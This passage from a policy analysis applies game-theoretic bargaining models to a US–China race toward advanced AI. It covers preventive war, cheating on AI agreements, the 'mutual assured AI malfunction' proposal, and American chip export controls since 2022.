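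A state might therefore go to war over a drop in its power that it thinks probably won't happen. It might also accept considerable risk without fighting. If the risk of a drop is 20 percent in every period, a deal is possible each time, but the chance of a drop within three periods is nearly 50 percent. Once the drop comes, the state has missed its chance to fight on good terms.

Patell and Guest rely on a threshold of this kind. They think the hardest case is one where America's rivals are very confident that it will gain a decisive advantage and want to use it against them. They find it more realistic that rivals would fear this but be quite unsure, in which case restraint could keep their concern below the level at which they would start a preventive conflict. In the example, lowering a rival's estimate of the chance of disaster from 30 to 20 percent would be enough. Nobody knows where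 real leaders' thresholds lie, and the 22 percent comes entirely from the assumed stakes, patience and losses from war, but the example does suggest that partial reassurance can work.

### Costlier wars

Making war more damaging has little effect at first. If war does 2 units of damage to the declining state instead of 1, fighting now is worth 3 to it instead of 4. But its threat to fight later is also weaker, so the rising state will concede less after the shift, and the best credible peace drops from 1.9 to 1. The advantage of war over peace therefore shrinks only from 2.1 to 2.

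Beyond that point, the state would get nothing from a war after the shift, so any further increase in the cost of war only makes fighting now less attractive. If the whole stake is worth 10, then once war costs more than 4, the declining state prefers even a peace in which it gets everything for one period and nothing afterwards. A nuclear war could easily cost that much, though a limited strike or sabotage might not.

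| Change to the basic case | War now | Best credible peace | Can a deal hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1.9 | No |
| First of six equal steps | 4 | 4.15 | Yes |
| 20 percent chance of the sudden drop | 4 | 4.06 | Yes |
| 30 percent chance of the sudden drop | 4 | 3.79 | No |
| War costs 2 | 3 | 1 | No |
| War costs 4.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Yes |

### Cheating on an agreement already made

Suppose two states have agreed to hold back some kind of AI development. In the theory of repeated games, rivals can keep such an agreement without anyone to enforce it, because each expects to lose the other's future cooperation if it cheats.

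The threat of punishment can sustain cooperation only if the players expect more rounds. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a version of the game in which each player gets 1 if both cooperate and −1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, that player gets 2 and the other gets −2. If both know which round is the last, both will cheat in it, since nobody can punish them afterwards. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they cheat from the start.

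An agreement on AI needn't have a fixed last round, but a state that gained a permanent lead would create one, because its rival could no longer make it regret cheating. This is the attraction of breakout, which means leaving an agreement, openly or secretly, to reach the forbidden capability before others can respond.

In a hypothetical example, continued cooperation is worth 10 to a state and a decisive lead is worth 50. A state that cheats has a 5 percent chance of gaining that lead in each period before its rival notices. Once the rival notices, it stops the attempt and cooperation ends, leaving the cheating state with nothing. Cheating is then worth about 4.9 if detection takes two periods (a 9.75 percent chance of success) and about 13.2 if it takes six (about 26 percent). It is worth more than cooperation if detection takes five periods or longer.

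This simplified example omits discounting and assumes that detection always takes the same time and always leads to an effective response. A government that cheated might also keep receiving the benefits of cooperation while it hid its work, which would make cheating more tempting. The example also assumes that the other side is honest, but a government that suspected its rival of cheating would value keeping its own word less.

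Punishment still matters while an attempt is under way. If a failed attempt brought an extra penalty of 10, say through sanctions or an attack, cheating would need eight periods of secrecy to be worthwhile, rather than six. But faster progress makes the agreement harder to sustain. If the chance of success rose from 5 to 15 percent per period, with no extra penalty for failure, cheating would be worthwhile even if detection took only two periods. An inspection system could therefore become inadequate just because AI research sped up, even if it worked as well as before.

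The available punishment may also change as a state gets closer to the forbidden capability. In separate work on nuclear nonproliferation deals, Bas and Coe argue that states are most likely to reach a deal when a programme is rudimentary or seems close to success, and less likely in between. The threat of sanctions enforces an early deal, while the threat of immediate conflict enforces a late one. A late deal must be more generous to the state giving up its programme, so a state that expects to get those better terms will turn down the early deal and keep working. The same could happen with AI if rivals offered large concessions only to a state on the verge of a breakthrough, though they would first have to recognise how close it was.

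### Is a faster race safer or more dangerous?

Two chapters in the collection by Kreps and colleagues reach opposite conclusions about speed. Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long, ambiguous period before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, when governments can't tell what their rivals are able or willing to do. She draws on Robert Jervis's account of the security dilemma, in which a state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe because they can't tell defensive steps from offensive ones. She attributes the repeated crises between the United States and the Soviet Union from 1945 to 1962, including those over Berlin and Cuba, to this kind of deep uncertainty. Governments might misjudge each other less if AI progressed faster and they could follow it through published tests and signs of how much compute developers were using. AGI could later help by forecasting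 how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade.

Miles Brundage thinks speed is itself the danger. Cold War rivals had years to develop ideas such as mutually assured destruction and to build diplomatic and military contacts. He expects AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months, as it already does among companies. A government that believed its rival was about to neutralize its nuclear deterrent might feel compelled to strike before it had the full facts. (He calls this "preemptive" war, though it would usually be preventive.) He also thinks competition is already making AI companies less cautious. They typically report giving outside testers a few days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier they sometimes held models back for many months.

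In the model's terms, Kreps is concerned with what the declining state believes about the odds, now and in the next period, while Brundage is concerned with how far those odds move before anyone can respond. Kreps's remedy works best on an information problem. The earlier numbers suggest that when the problem is commitment, clarity can make war either more or less likely. A declining state that sees a 30 percent chance of the sudden drop will fight if it stays uncertain. If it could learn the truth first, it would fight only in the 30 percent of cases where the drop was coming. But a state that sees a 20 percent chance will stay at peace if it remains uncertain, and learning the truth would lead it to fight one time in five. Visible progress therefore calms a state that has overestimated the danger but alarms one that has underestimated it. Bas and Coe's 2016 model gives another reason for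 caution, since better monitoring of a nuclear programme can encourage proliferation instead of preventing it.

"Faster" can also mean either that AGI arrives sooner with both countries advancing together, or that one country suddenly pulls ahead. In the first case, their odds against each other might hardly change. Kreps's argument supports the first kind of speed, while Brundage's warning about war applies mostly to the second. A race could bring both, particularly if AI began to speed up AI research in one country before the other.

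Kreps also assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away and that important governments could see a fair amount of each other's progress. If Brundage's forecast for 2027 is even roughly right, the wait that worries Kreps will be short anyway, and her argument gives little reason to hurry further. Her assumption about transparency is harder to defend, since she concedes that a state which reveals its progress may lose out to one that doesn't, and that China might see an advantage in secrecy. She hopes that rivals would disclose information in small, checkable steps because they all want to avoid catastrophic mistakes. The collection's editors suggest that the dispute depends partly on whether competition would make such openness less likely.

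It is also uncertain whether AGI would resolve the misunderstandings once it existed. Rendall and colleagues accept that it might be less prone than people to emotional and cognitive errors, and that it could help monitor agreements. But they point out that a government could enter a confrontation without knowing that a secret cyberattack had compromised its systems. They also cite Kenneth Payne's suggestion that an AI built to assume rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

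Fearon's case for nuclear deterrence doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, but Fearon finds it plausible that a shorter timeline would be more destabilizing because governments would be more likely to panic. This gives some support to Brundage's position. Past arms control agreements took years to negotiate, as did the research needed to verify them, and Brundage concludes that governments should begin that work on AI before a crisis.

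## Would a state strike a rival's AI projects?

In the bargaining model, the declining state can stop the shift in power only by fighting a war for the whole stake. A government worried about a rival's AI could instead try to disable the rival's data centres or disrupt its development work, and leave the rest of the country alone. The attacker should lose less in a narrow attack than in a war, so the threat of one may be easier to believe. But a narrow attack may achieve less, since the rival can rebuild, and the attack could start the war the attacker hoped to avoid.

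### When an attack would look worthwhile

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, assume that rapid progress towards AGI continues and ask whether it would tempt states to go to war. The policy research organisation RAND published a version of the study as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Clark (2025), in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables in the study's framework: the shift in power that leaders expect, how well preventive action would work, what its downsides would be, and how inevitable leaders think conflict with the rival is.

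Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first country to keep its lead. Clark adds that a lagging country may feel it has time to catch up if AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces.

How well an attack would work depends on how developers build AGI. If AGI requires a few enormous data centres, a rival could set it back by disabling them. In that case, the study recommends dispersing the data centres, hardening them and building spares, so that no single site is critical.

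The last two variables, cost and the inevitability of conflict, are hard to separate. According to the passages that Clark quotes, leaders might gamble on force if they expected AGI to leave them at the mercy of "enemies committed to their destruction" and also thought they could attack without setting off a general war. These beliefs are in tension, because the rival must be hostile enough to ruin them once it is stronger, yet cautious enough today not to start a general war over an attack on its most valuable projects. A leader could believe both, for instance by expecting nuclear weapons to restrain the rival now but not later. But it is hard to hold both beliefs, which helps to explain why the study's overall estimate is low. The inevitability variable also covers a rival that would make excessive demands without ever attacking, which is the peace that Fearon's declining state fears.

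Burdette and Demelash analyse three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

The bargaining model gives one reason for this order. Once its rival starts to catch up, a state with a monopoly is declining from a very strong position. Suppose it would win a war today with probability 0.9, but only 0.5 after its rival catches up. With the same patience as before and war losses of 4.5, fighting now is worth 4.5 to it and the best credible peace is worth 1.45, so it attacks. It would prefer war as long as its losses were below 8, out of a total stake of 10. A state trying to stop a rival's monopoly starts from even odds, and would prefer peace if its losses were above 4, as in the earlier example. Losses from nuclear retaliation could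 exceed either figure.

### What leaders believe about AI

Karl Mueller's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues distinguishes what AI can do from what leaders believe it can do. Even if AI could never make a disarming nuclear strike possible, a government might attack to stop a rival it feared was close to that capability. So even if Fearon's technical case for nuclear deterrence is right, war could still break out unless the governments concerned find it convincing.

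*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of RAND exercises about how the American government should respond to AGI. Participants who thought AGI would give an advantage to whoever moved first wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures. This is limited evidence about whether a state would strike a rival's AI projects, because an aggressive response need not be an attack and people in an exercise don't have to live with the consequences.

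RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, which analyzes how states might respond to a rival about to win the race to AGI, suggests that uncertainty could make leaders more or less likely to act. Not knowing what AGI will do may make the pressure to act especially strong, but leaders may also hesitate to take a huge risk when they can't tell how large or how close the danger is. This fits the earlier example, in which the declining state fought over a 30 percent chance of a sudden drop in its power but not over a 20 percent chance.

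Clark warns that advisers who explain to governments how powerful AI could become might also make leaders more willing to attack. For now, neither the United States nor China seems close to being willing to do so. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* describes American officials as confident that their country is ahead and can stay there. According to most reports, Chinese officials and experts expect a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Mazarr accepts that this could change if a single, obvious threshold appeared.

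### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect leaders to become much more alarmed. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they propose "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), in which any state that bids for sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The sabotage could range from covert disruption to physical attacks on infrastructure. They argue that a rival would feel threatened whether the leading state kept control of its AI or lost it, and so would have no acceptable reason to wait.

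In a forum essay, OscarD explains the commitment problem behind such a strike. Other countries can normally punish a government that breaks a treaty by cutting back trade and military cooperation. A government with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore them, so they could put little trust in its earlier promises. OscarD thinks that a country that developed superintelligence alone would more likely than not gain such an advantage, and concludes that there is a significant risk of war beforehand. If that country could guarantee that it would share the wealth and leave others alone, they would much prefer accepting its superintelligence to risking a nuclear war. OscarD gives no probability of war, and the conclusion depends heavily on the estimate of a decisive advantage, which Fearon and others dispute.

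Delaney separates two claims that readers of the proposal have often confused. The descriptive claim is that MAIM is already the default, because AI projects are vulnerable and rivals have good reason to attack a dangerous one. The other claim is that governments should make this situation more stable, so that the United States and China improve their AI slowly and together under the continued threat of sabotage.

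The stabilising effect is supposed to resemble that of mutually assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked. If a bid for monopoly would provoke a crippling response, no government should have reason to make one. Hendrycks and colleagues contrast this with a voluntary halt, which they expect would lack enforcement, and with a single government project aimed at global dominance, which they think would be destabilising. For bargaining theory, the arrangement is attractive because no state has to rely on a rival's promise. The threatened state has its own reasons to enforce the limit.

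Mazarr thinks the nuclear comparison is backwards. Cold War deterrence held because neither side could gain from striking first, whereas MAIM requires each side to be able and ready to do so. A Cold War government could leave its rival's missiles alone and remain fairly safe, but under MAIM peace lasts only while each government considers the other's research tolerable.

### Thresholds, visibility and escalation

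*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) is an early RAND critique of the proposal. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja later replied to the critics, and Delaney drew on their reply and several critiques to collect the strongest arguments on each side.

The critics' most basic complaint is that nobody knows what would trigger an attack. Unlike a nuclear strike, which is a distinct event, AI becomes more dangerous gradually. Even when AI starts to improve itself is unclear. A government could expand its computing capacity and training runs in steps so small that none seemed worth a confrontation.

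Delaney answers that a vague threat can still deter. NATO has no clear threshold for shooting down a Russian aircraft, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that its incursions would always go unpunished. Delaney adds that a state could show where its limits lie by starting with minor disruption and leaving time to negotiate before escalating. This seems plausible against a rival that is testing limits over several years, but it would work less well against one that needed only a few undisturbed months. Mild early attacks would also teach that rival what to protect.

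Poor visibility makes the threshold harder to enforce. OscarD points out that satellites can help outsiders estimate a data centre's capacity but can't reveal which algorithms it runs. Rehman and colleagues doubt that intelligence on a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify a war. In Mazarr's summary of their argument, each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia" and could easily misread what it saw.

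Delaney is more optimistic about espionage and thinks China would have time to notice an acceleration that lasted months or years. An unexpected algorithmic breakthrough might not leave enough time. Even if China knew exactly what an American laboratory was doing, it might not think the work mattered, because many influential people there doubt that the present approach to language models will lead to superintelligence.

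Analysts also disagree about whether an attack could succeed. Rehman and colleagues say that neither country can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Delaney replies that compute is still highly centralised, and that protecting or dispersing it would take the leader time and money. Both could be right if hundreds of sites can run AI but only a few can train the most advanced systems. In that case, the threat would weaken as developers learned to spread training across many sites. Delaney also suggests that a government might hesitate to use its own models for military purposes if it suspected a rival had tampered with them, so sabotage could reduce their value without destroying anything.

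A strike could also escalate. Cyberattacks between rivals are already common, but missile strikes on another great power's civilian companies would be far outside current practice. Because AI infrastructure also supports the wider economy and the armed forces, the victim might see a limited attack as the start of a much larger one. China might hold back because it expects fierce retaliation, or Washington might dismiss China's warnings as a bluff.

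The most damaging objection to deterrence is about timing. Rehman and colleagues argue that a state which reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could use it to block the attack. If so, the leading state has a reason to hurry and its rival has a reason to strike early, on weaker evidence. Rehman and colleagues fear a "hair-trigger" standoff, the opposite of what Hendrycks and colleagues intend.

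### How likely is it?

Delaney assumes that the United States is ahead, divides the argument into three steps, and estimates the probability of each. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect to be disempowered. If it does, he gives a 60 percent chance that it will take action that delays American AI by at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives his estimate of about 25 percent that all three will happen.

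| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose nearly all its power | 1 − 0.7 | 30% |
| China expects this but does not cause a six-month delay | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
| China causes the delay and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | about 25% |
| China causes the delay and the United States does not back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | about 17% |

The 25 percent covers only cases where China has already done something that slowed American development, so it doesn't measure the chance that deterrence works without such action. Delaney allows that the United States might avoid an open race if it foresaw this sequence. The outcome in the last row is the dangerous one, but it might not lead to war, since American developers could continue at protected sites.

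These figures are far higher than the low risk that Burdette and Demelash find, but Delaney counts cyberattacks and covert sabotage as well as missile strikes, and thinks the milder actions are much more likely. Both estimates could be right if there were a lot of sabotage and very little war. All of Delaney's numbers are one analyst's judgement, and no data supports choosing 60 percent over 40 percent at any step.

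### Protecting, threatening and reassuring

If the risk of attack is real, a state developing advanced AI will want to prevent it. Mueller's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues offers three approaches, according to the editors' summary. The state can protect its projects by hardening, hiding or duplicating them, so that an attack seems likely to fail. It can threaten retaliation, so that an attack seems too costly. Or it can reassure its rival, for example through transparency or an agreement to share technology, so that leaving the projects alone seems better than attacking them.

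In the model, protection reduces the declining state's chance of stopping the shift by attacking, retaliation increases the harm it would suffer for trying, and reassurance makes peace more valuable to it. Only reassurance reduces the fear of the future that motivates the attack, while the other two make it harder for the state to act on that fear.

A state can't easily retaliate for covert sabotage of its AI projects if it doesn't know who was responsible, and a threat of massive punishment for a minor, deniable attack is hard to believe. Hiding a project protects it but also gives a nervous rival less information, making that rival harder to reassure.

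Several RAND researchers nevertheless build their strategies around protection. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it. Mazarr combines resilience with better intelligence, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and formal American and Chinese commitments not to attack each other's AI progress. He concedes that there is too little trust for such pledges to be enough by themselves. They would face the usual commitment problem, since a government that came to fear a decisive loss of power would have a strong reason to break its pledge.

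This advice conflicts directly with MAIM, which works only if AI projects remain vulnerable. According to Delaney, supporters of MAIM should want data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and should accept less than the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what is going on. People who would rather see the United States race ahead should want hardened sites and dispersed training. No government can fully follow both sets of advice, and American companies have commercial reasons to protect their systems whatever strategists prefer.

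### Does the threat of sabotage solve the commitment problem?

A declining state would strike its rival's AI projects if sabotage always worked and had no downsides. It could then block the shift in power at any time, so it would not need to fight a war today.

In the basic example, war now is worth 4 to the declining state. Suppose the state can try sabotage instead, and that success keeps the odds even for another period. If sabotage works half the time, waiting is worth at most 3.25, so the state still prefers war. Waiting is better only if sabotage works at least 78 percent of the time, or about 85 percent if each attempt lowers the state's payoff by 0.2. Even then, the rising state has to keep offering the declining state the entire stake.

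The threat of sabotage must also deter the rising state. In the earlier example of cheating on an agreement, cooperation was worth 10, a decisive lead 50 and a failed attempt nothing. A state with those payoffs will try for the lead if its chance of success is above 20 percent, so sabotage would have to stop at least four in five attempts to deter it.

The reliability of sabotage can also change. Suppose sabotage works 90 percent of the time today, but the rising state is building defences that will cut this to 50 percent next period. The declining state waits today because relying on sabotage is worth up to 4.33, but it prefers war once the defences are ready. The rising state might promise to leave its projects exposed, but this promise would be as hard to keep as any other. In this case, the threat of sabotage postpones the commitment problem and moves it from the AI itself to the defences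 around it.

Even if the threat remains effective, the two states still have to bargain over where the threshold lies. Below it, the leader can keep adding capability in small steps, and the declining state may lose its position peacefully, as in Fearon's territorial case. If power jumps instead, the declining state has to foresee the jump and act in time. MAIM's threat is therefore largely unnecessary if change is gradual, as Mazarr expects, and governments would have very little time to use it well if change is sudden, as Hendrycks and colleagues fear.

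The threat of a strike is more promising as a way to enforce an agreement than as a substitute for one, because a strike would penalize a violator before it became too powerful for the penalty to matter. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to sabotage American projects, it would probably also accept limits on its own projects, which would make it easier for the United States to slow down. But unless each side knew that the other was complying, it would be tempted to secretly break out of the agreement first.

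The arrangement would also have to remain mutual. A country with a large lead might be able to defend its own data centres while disrupting its rivals', and Burdette and Demelash think an attack to preserve a monopoly is the more likely kind. Sabotage would then keep the leader ahead and leave the others with less to bargain with.

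## Are chip export controls preventive action?

A government worried about a rival's AI can refuse to sell chips to the rival rather than resort to bombing or hacking. Economic denial of this kind counts as preventive action if its purpose is to stop the rival from becoming stronger later. The American controls on exports of AI chips to China are the obvious candidate, but American officials have given more than one reason for them and have changed the controls several times.

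### The controls since 2022

For years, the United States used a "sliding scale" in export policy, trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), President Biden's adviser rejected this approach and argued that the country must "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

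Three weeks later, in October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It justified the rules by citing the chips' military uses. A year later, it extended the restrictions to chip sales in other countries to companies headquartered in China. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the 2023 rule didn't clearly stop a Chinese company from renting computing power in someone else's data centre. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips.

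In January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. In May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, as The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) recounts. The Trump administration then loosened the controls on China. It cleared the H20, one of Nvidia's weaker AI chips, in mid-2025, and in December it said that approved Chinese customers could buy the much more capable H200.

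Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that BIS set in January 2026 for exporting H200 chips to China and Macau. Companies could ship at most half as many there as they shipped to US customers. Independent testers had to examine the chips in the United States, and the US government collected a 25 percent tariff on them. The government still banned sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips to China.

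Few H200 chips reached China at first. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reported that Washington had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy them, but Nvidia had delivered none because the buyers had pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government. Several large internet companies later obtained about 10,000 each. In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200. This was about 2 percent of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Another 600,000 or so H200 chips were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not yet let them in. On November 17, Nvidia announced that it had stopped these shipments, without explaining why.

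Since November 19, 2026, BIS has also required exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies remote access to more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also covers most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), so their existing services can continue until mid-February 2027.

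### Denying military uses or slowing China's rise?

The official purpose is narrower than Sullivan's. BIS (2026) described the November rule as keeping others from evading existing restrictions and from using sensitive technology to threaten national security. Denying technology for this purpose does not require a preventive motive. A government might keep militarily useful goods from an adversary even if it expected the balance of power to stay the same, much as it would refuse to sell that adversary missiles.

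The details of the rules suggest a broader aim. They apply to companies based on where they are headquartered, even those with no known military customers. The limit on rented compute is equivalent to about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An army could probably pick out vehicles in satellite images with fewer chips, but a company could not train an advanced general-purpose model with so few.

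The best defence of the official rationale is that nobody can reliably separate military from civilian AI. A model trained for office work may later help to plan a military operation, and an exporter can more easily check who owns a data centre's customers than what those customers do with the chips. BIS might therefore write broad rules even if its purpose is narrow. The November rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that suggests products and videos, so it isn't an attempt to deny China all large-scale computing.

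One of the reported reasons for selling the H200 was preventive, even though the decision looks like a retreat from preventive action. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials concluded that selling an older chip while withholding newer ones could slow China's drive to build its own, without giving up the American lead. The H200 is two generations behind Rubin, so this was close to the sliding scale that Sullivan had rejected. The decision also had commercial motives. Nvidia had lobbied for months, and the official in charge of export controls said the sales would strengthen the American technology industry.

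On this evidence, the controls of 2022 to 2024 fit the definition of preventive action fairly well, although Sullivan's speech supports this better than the stated purpose of the rules does. The policy from 2025 is harder to classify, because the administration was also trying to earn money, help American companies and preserve a trade truce.

Whether the controls are preventive also depends on which state is declining, because in the bargaining model it is the declining state that takes preventive action. Sullivan described a competitor "determined to overtake U.S. technological leadership", which would make the United States the declining state and its controls preventive. But if American AI is about to pull ahead, the United States is the rising state, and the controls make the shift against China larger. American officials might believe the controls prevent a dangerous shift in power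 while Chinese officials believe they cause one.

### Slowing the rise

*Hassling* (Schram 2021) suggests that limited preventive action can prevent a larger war. "Hassling" is low-level conflict that weakens its target. If a state is rising too fast for any peaceful bargain to be possible, hassling can slow it enough that its rival no longer wants a preventive war, and both states may be better off.

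In the basic case described earlier, the declining state fights because its chance of winning is about to fall from 0.5 to 0.2. Suppose it can impose controls that permanently keep that chance from falling below 0.45, at a cost of 0.1 in lost sales. The best peace is then worth 4.05 to it and fighting now is worth 4, so a deal is possible. If the lost sales cost it 0.2, the best peace is worth 3.95 and it still prefers war. So controls prevent war here only if they limit the shift enough and cost the state that imposes them little.

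Chip controls are meant to work like hassling. With less compute, Chinese developers should train and run fewer advanced systems, so any power China gains from AI should arrive more slowly. But if the controls only delay the shift, they postpone the decision about war, much as unreliable sabotage does.

Schram's cases of hassling are all military: Israel's 2007 attack on a suspected Syrian reactor, American operations against Iraq from 1991 to 2003, and Russian operations in Ukraine from 2014. The United States launched a full-scale invasion of Iraq in 2003, and Russia did the same in Ukraine in 2022, so hassling may have delayed those wars but did not prevent them. Bombing a reactor destroys it, whereas a chip ban leaves Chinese factories intact and gives them customers who can no longer buy from Nvidia. If the ban makes China's own chip industry grow faster, it could slow China's rise for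 a few years but strengthen it afterwards.

Being better at hassling doesn't always help either. Schram's later paper *When Deterrence Fails* considers a rising state that chooses how fast to grow without knowing how well its rival can hassle it. If the rival is better at hassling, the rising state can respond in ways that make the outcome worse. China is in a somewhat similar position, since it can't be sure how much further Washington could tighten the controls. It might respond by slowing down, but it might also stockpile chips and hide its progress.

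### Making the prize smaller

Liu and Wen (2021), in *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*, describe a different way that restricting trade could prevent war. In their model, it is the rising state that keeps a trade barrier in place. The barrier makes the market that the two states might fight over less valuable, so the declining state has less to gain from fighting, even though the barrier doesn't slow the shift in power.

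The argument depends on Liu and Wen's assumption that if the states fight, nobody ever removes the barrier, so the winner gets a permanently smaller market. If they stay at peace, the rising state will remove the barrier once power has shifted, and the market will reach its full value.

Suppose that, in the basic case, the barrier cuts the value of each period's stake from 1 to 0.4. War now gives the declining state an even chance of winning a stream worth 4 instead of 10, minus a loss of 1 from fighting, so war is worth 1. Next period, with the barrier gone and its chance of winning down to 0.2, war will also be worth 1 to it, which is worth 0.9 today. The rising state can offer it up to 0.4 now plus that future, for a total of 1.3, which is more than war is worth, so the declining state can accept. If the barrier only halves the stake, war is worth 1.5 and the best peaceful offer is worth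 1.4, so the two states fight. In this example, a barrier has to destroy a little more than half of the stake to keep the peace.

The rising state must also prefer this arrangement to removing the barrier and fighting over the full market. It does in this example, because the peace is worth up to 8.4 to it and the war only 4, but it might choose war if fighting caused small enough losses.

Liu and Wen use the model to explain why the United States and China traded fairly peacefully for decades before the trade war of 2018. In their account, barriers kept the market small until China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Trade then grew enormously, power shifted faster, and the United States had more to gain from a preventive trade war. The sequence fits their explanation, but many other things changed over the same period, including China's foreign policy. Liu and Wen also expected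 the pandemic and its economic effects to reduce conflict between the two countries, but the United States imposed the first chip controls in October 2022.

The model fits those controls poorly. Liu and Wen count embargoes and prohibitive tariffs as forms of "war", so an American ban on chip sales would be the preventive war in their model, not the barrier that averts it. Beijing's limits on H200 imports look more like the barrier, because China is the state whose rise the United States fears. But China seems to want the limits so that it depends less on American technology, which could increase its power later. The prize in an AI race is also much larger than the trade in chips. A country that expected AI to bring military dominance would still want it even if nobody in China could buy from Nvidia.

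*Hassling as Money Burning* combines the two mechanisms by describing low-level conflict that might continue after a larger war and so reduce what the victor would win. A chip ban could well outlast a war, but it would discourage fighting only if it made victory less valuable.

### When being cut off causes a war

The political scientist Dale Copeland is the best-known proponent of the opposite argument. In his trade expectations theory, economic dependence can encourage peace or war, depending on whether leaders expect trade to continue. A country that relies on imports and expects to keep receiving them has a strong reason to avoid war. If it expects others to cut it off, it has a reason to fight before the shortage weakens it.

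His main example is Japan in 1941. Trade restrictions that began during the Depression had already led Japanese leaders to expect economic and military decline. In July 1941, after Japan moved troops into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japanese assets, which in practice ended oil sales. Japan had bought most of its oil from the United States and had perhaps two years' supply in reserve. That December it attacked, partly to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies while its navy still had fuel.

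In the bargaining model, chip controls can give China a reason to go to war if it is the declining state. Suppose American progress in AI would by itself reduce China's chance of winning a war from 0.5 to 0.45. The best credible peace is then worth 4.15 to China and fighting is worth 4, so a deal is possible. If chip controls double the fall, so that China's chance drops to 0.4, the best peace is worth only 3.7. China would then do better by fighting, even if Washington intended the controls as a safe substitute for force.

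The comparison with 1941 has serious limits, though. An oil embargo would eventually have stopped the fleet Japan already had, but chips keep working for years, so a country that can't buy more falls behind instead of running out. Japan could also hope to capture the oil it needed. China could not count on getting chips by invading Taiwan, where TSMC makes the H200, because the factories would have to survive and would still depend on foreign equipment and skilled engineers. China also has substitutes, and both sides have nuclear weapons, which make war far more destructive than it is in the example.

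In one respect, the chip controls give China less chance to end them through concessions than the embargo gave Japan. American officials wanted Japan to withdraw its troops from China, so Japan could at least have tried to end the embargo by withdrawing them. A policy of keeping the largest possible lead has no such condition, so China could offer nothing to end it short of falling further behind.

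So far, China has responded to the controls with economic measures, not force. This is reassuring, but the evidence covers only four years, during which no government has come close to gaining a decisive advantage from AI.

### What the controls have achieved

The controls have kept most of the newest chips from being sold directly to China, but they have been much less successful at keeping Chinese companies from using those chips. Renting foreign data centres was common enough that the investment bank Jefferies expects the November rules to cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Licensed sales to China, at the October quarter's rate, would be less than $10 billion a year. The forecast is a rough guide at best, because some of the chips it covers may not have been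 for Chinese customers. Nvidia expects no effect on its total revenue, since other buyers are waiting for the same chips. If so, the rules would increase other countries' compute as well as reduce China's.

Smuggling is harder to measure. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical "fingerprints" in leading Chinese open-weight models, suggesting that developers trained them on Blackwell chips. American officials had already accused DeepSeek and Moonshot AI of using such chips. The fingerprints are good evidence that Chinese developers have had access to banned hardware. But they presumably can't show whether the chips were in China or in a rented data centre abroad, so they are weak evidence about how many chips were smuggled into China.

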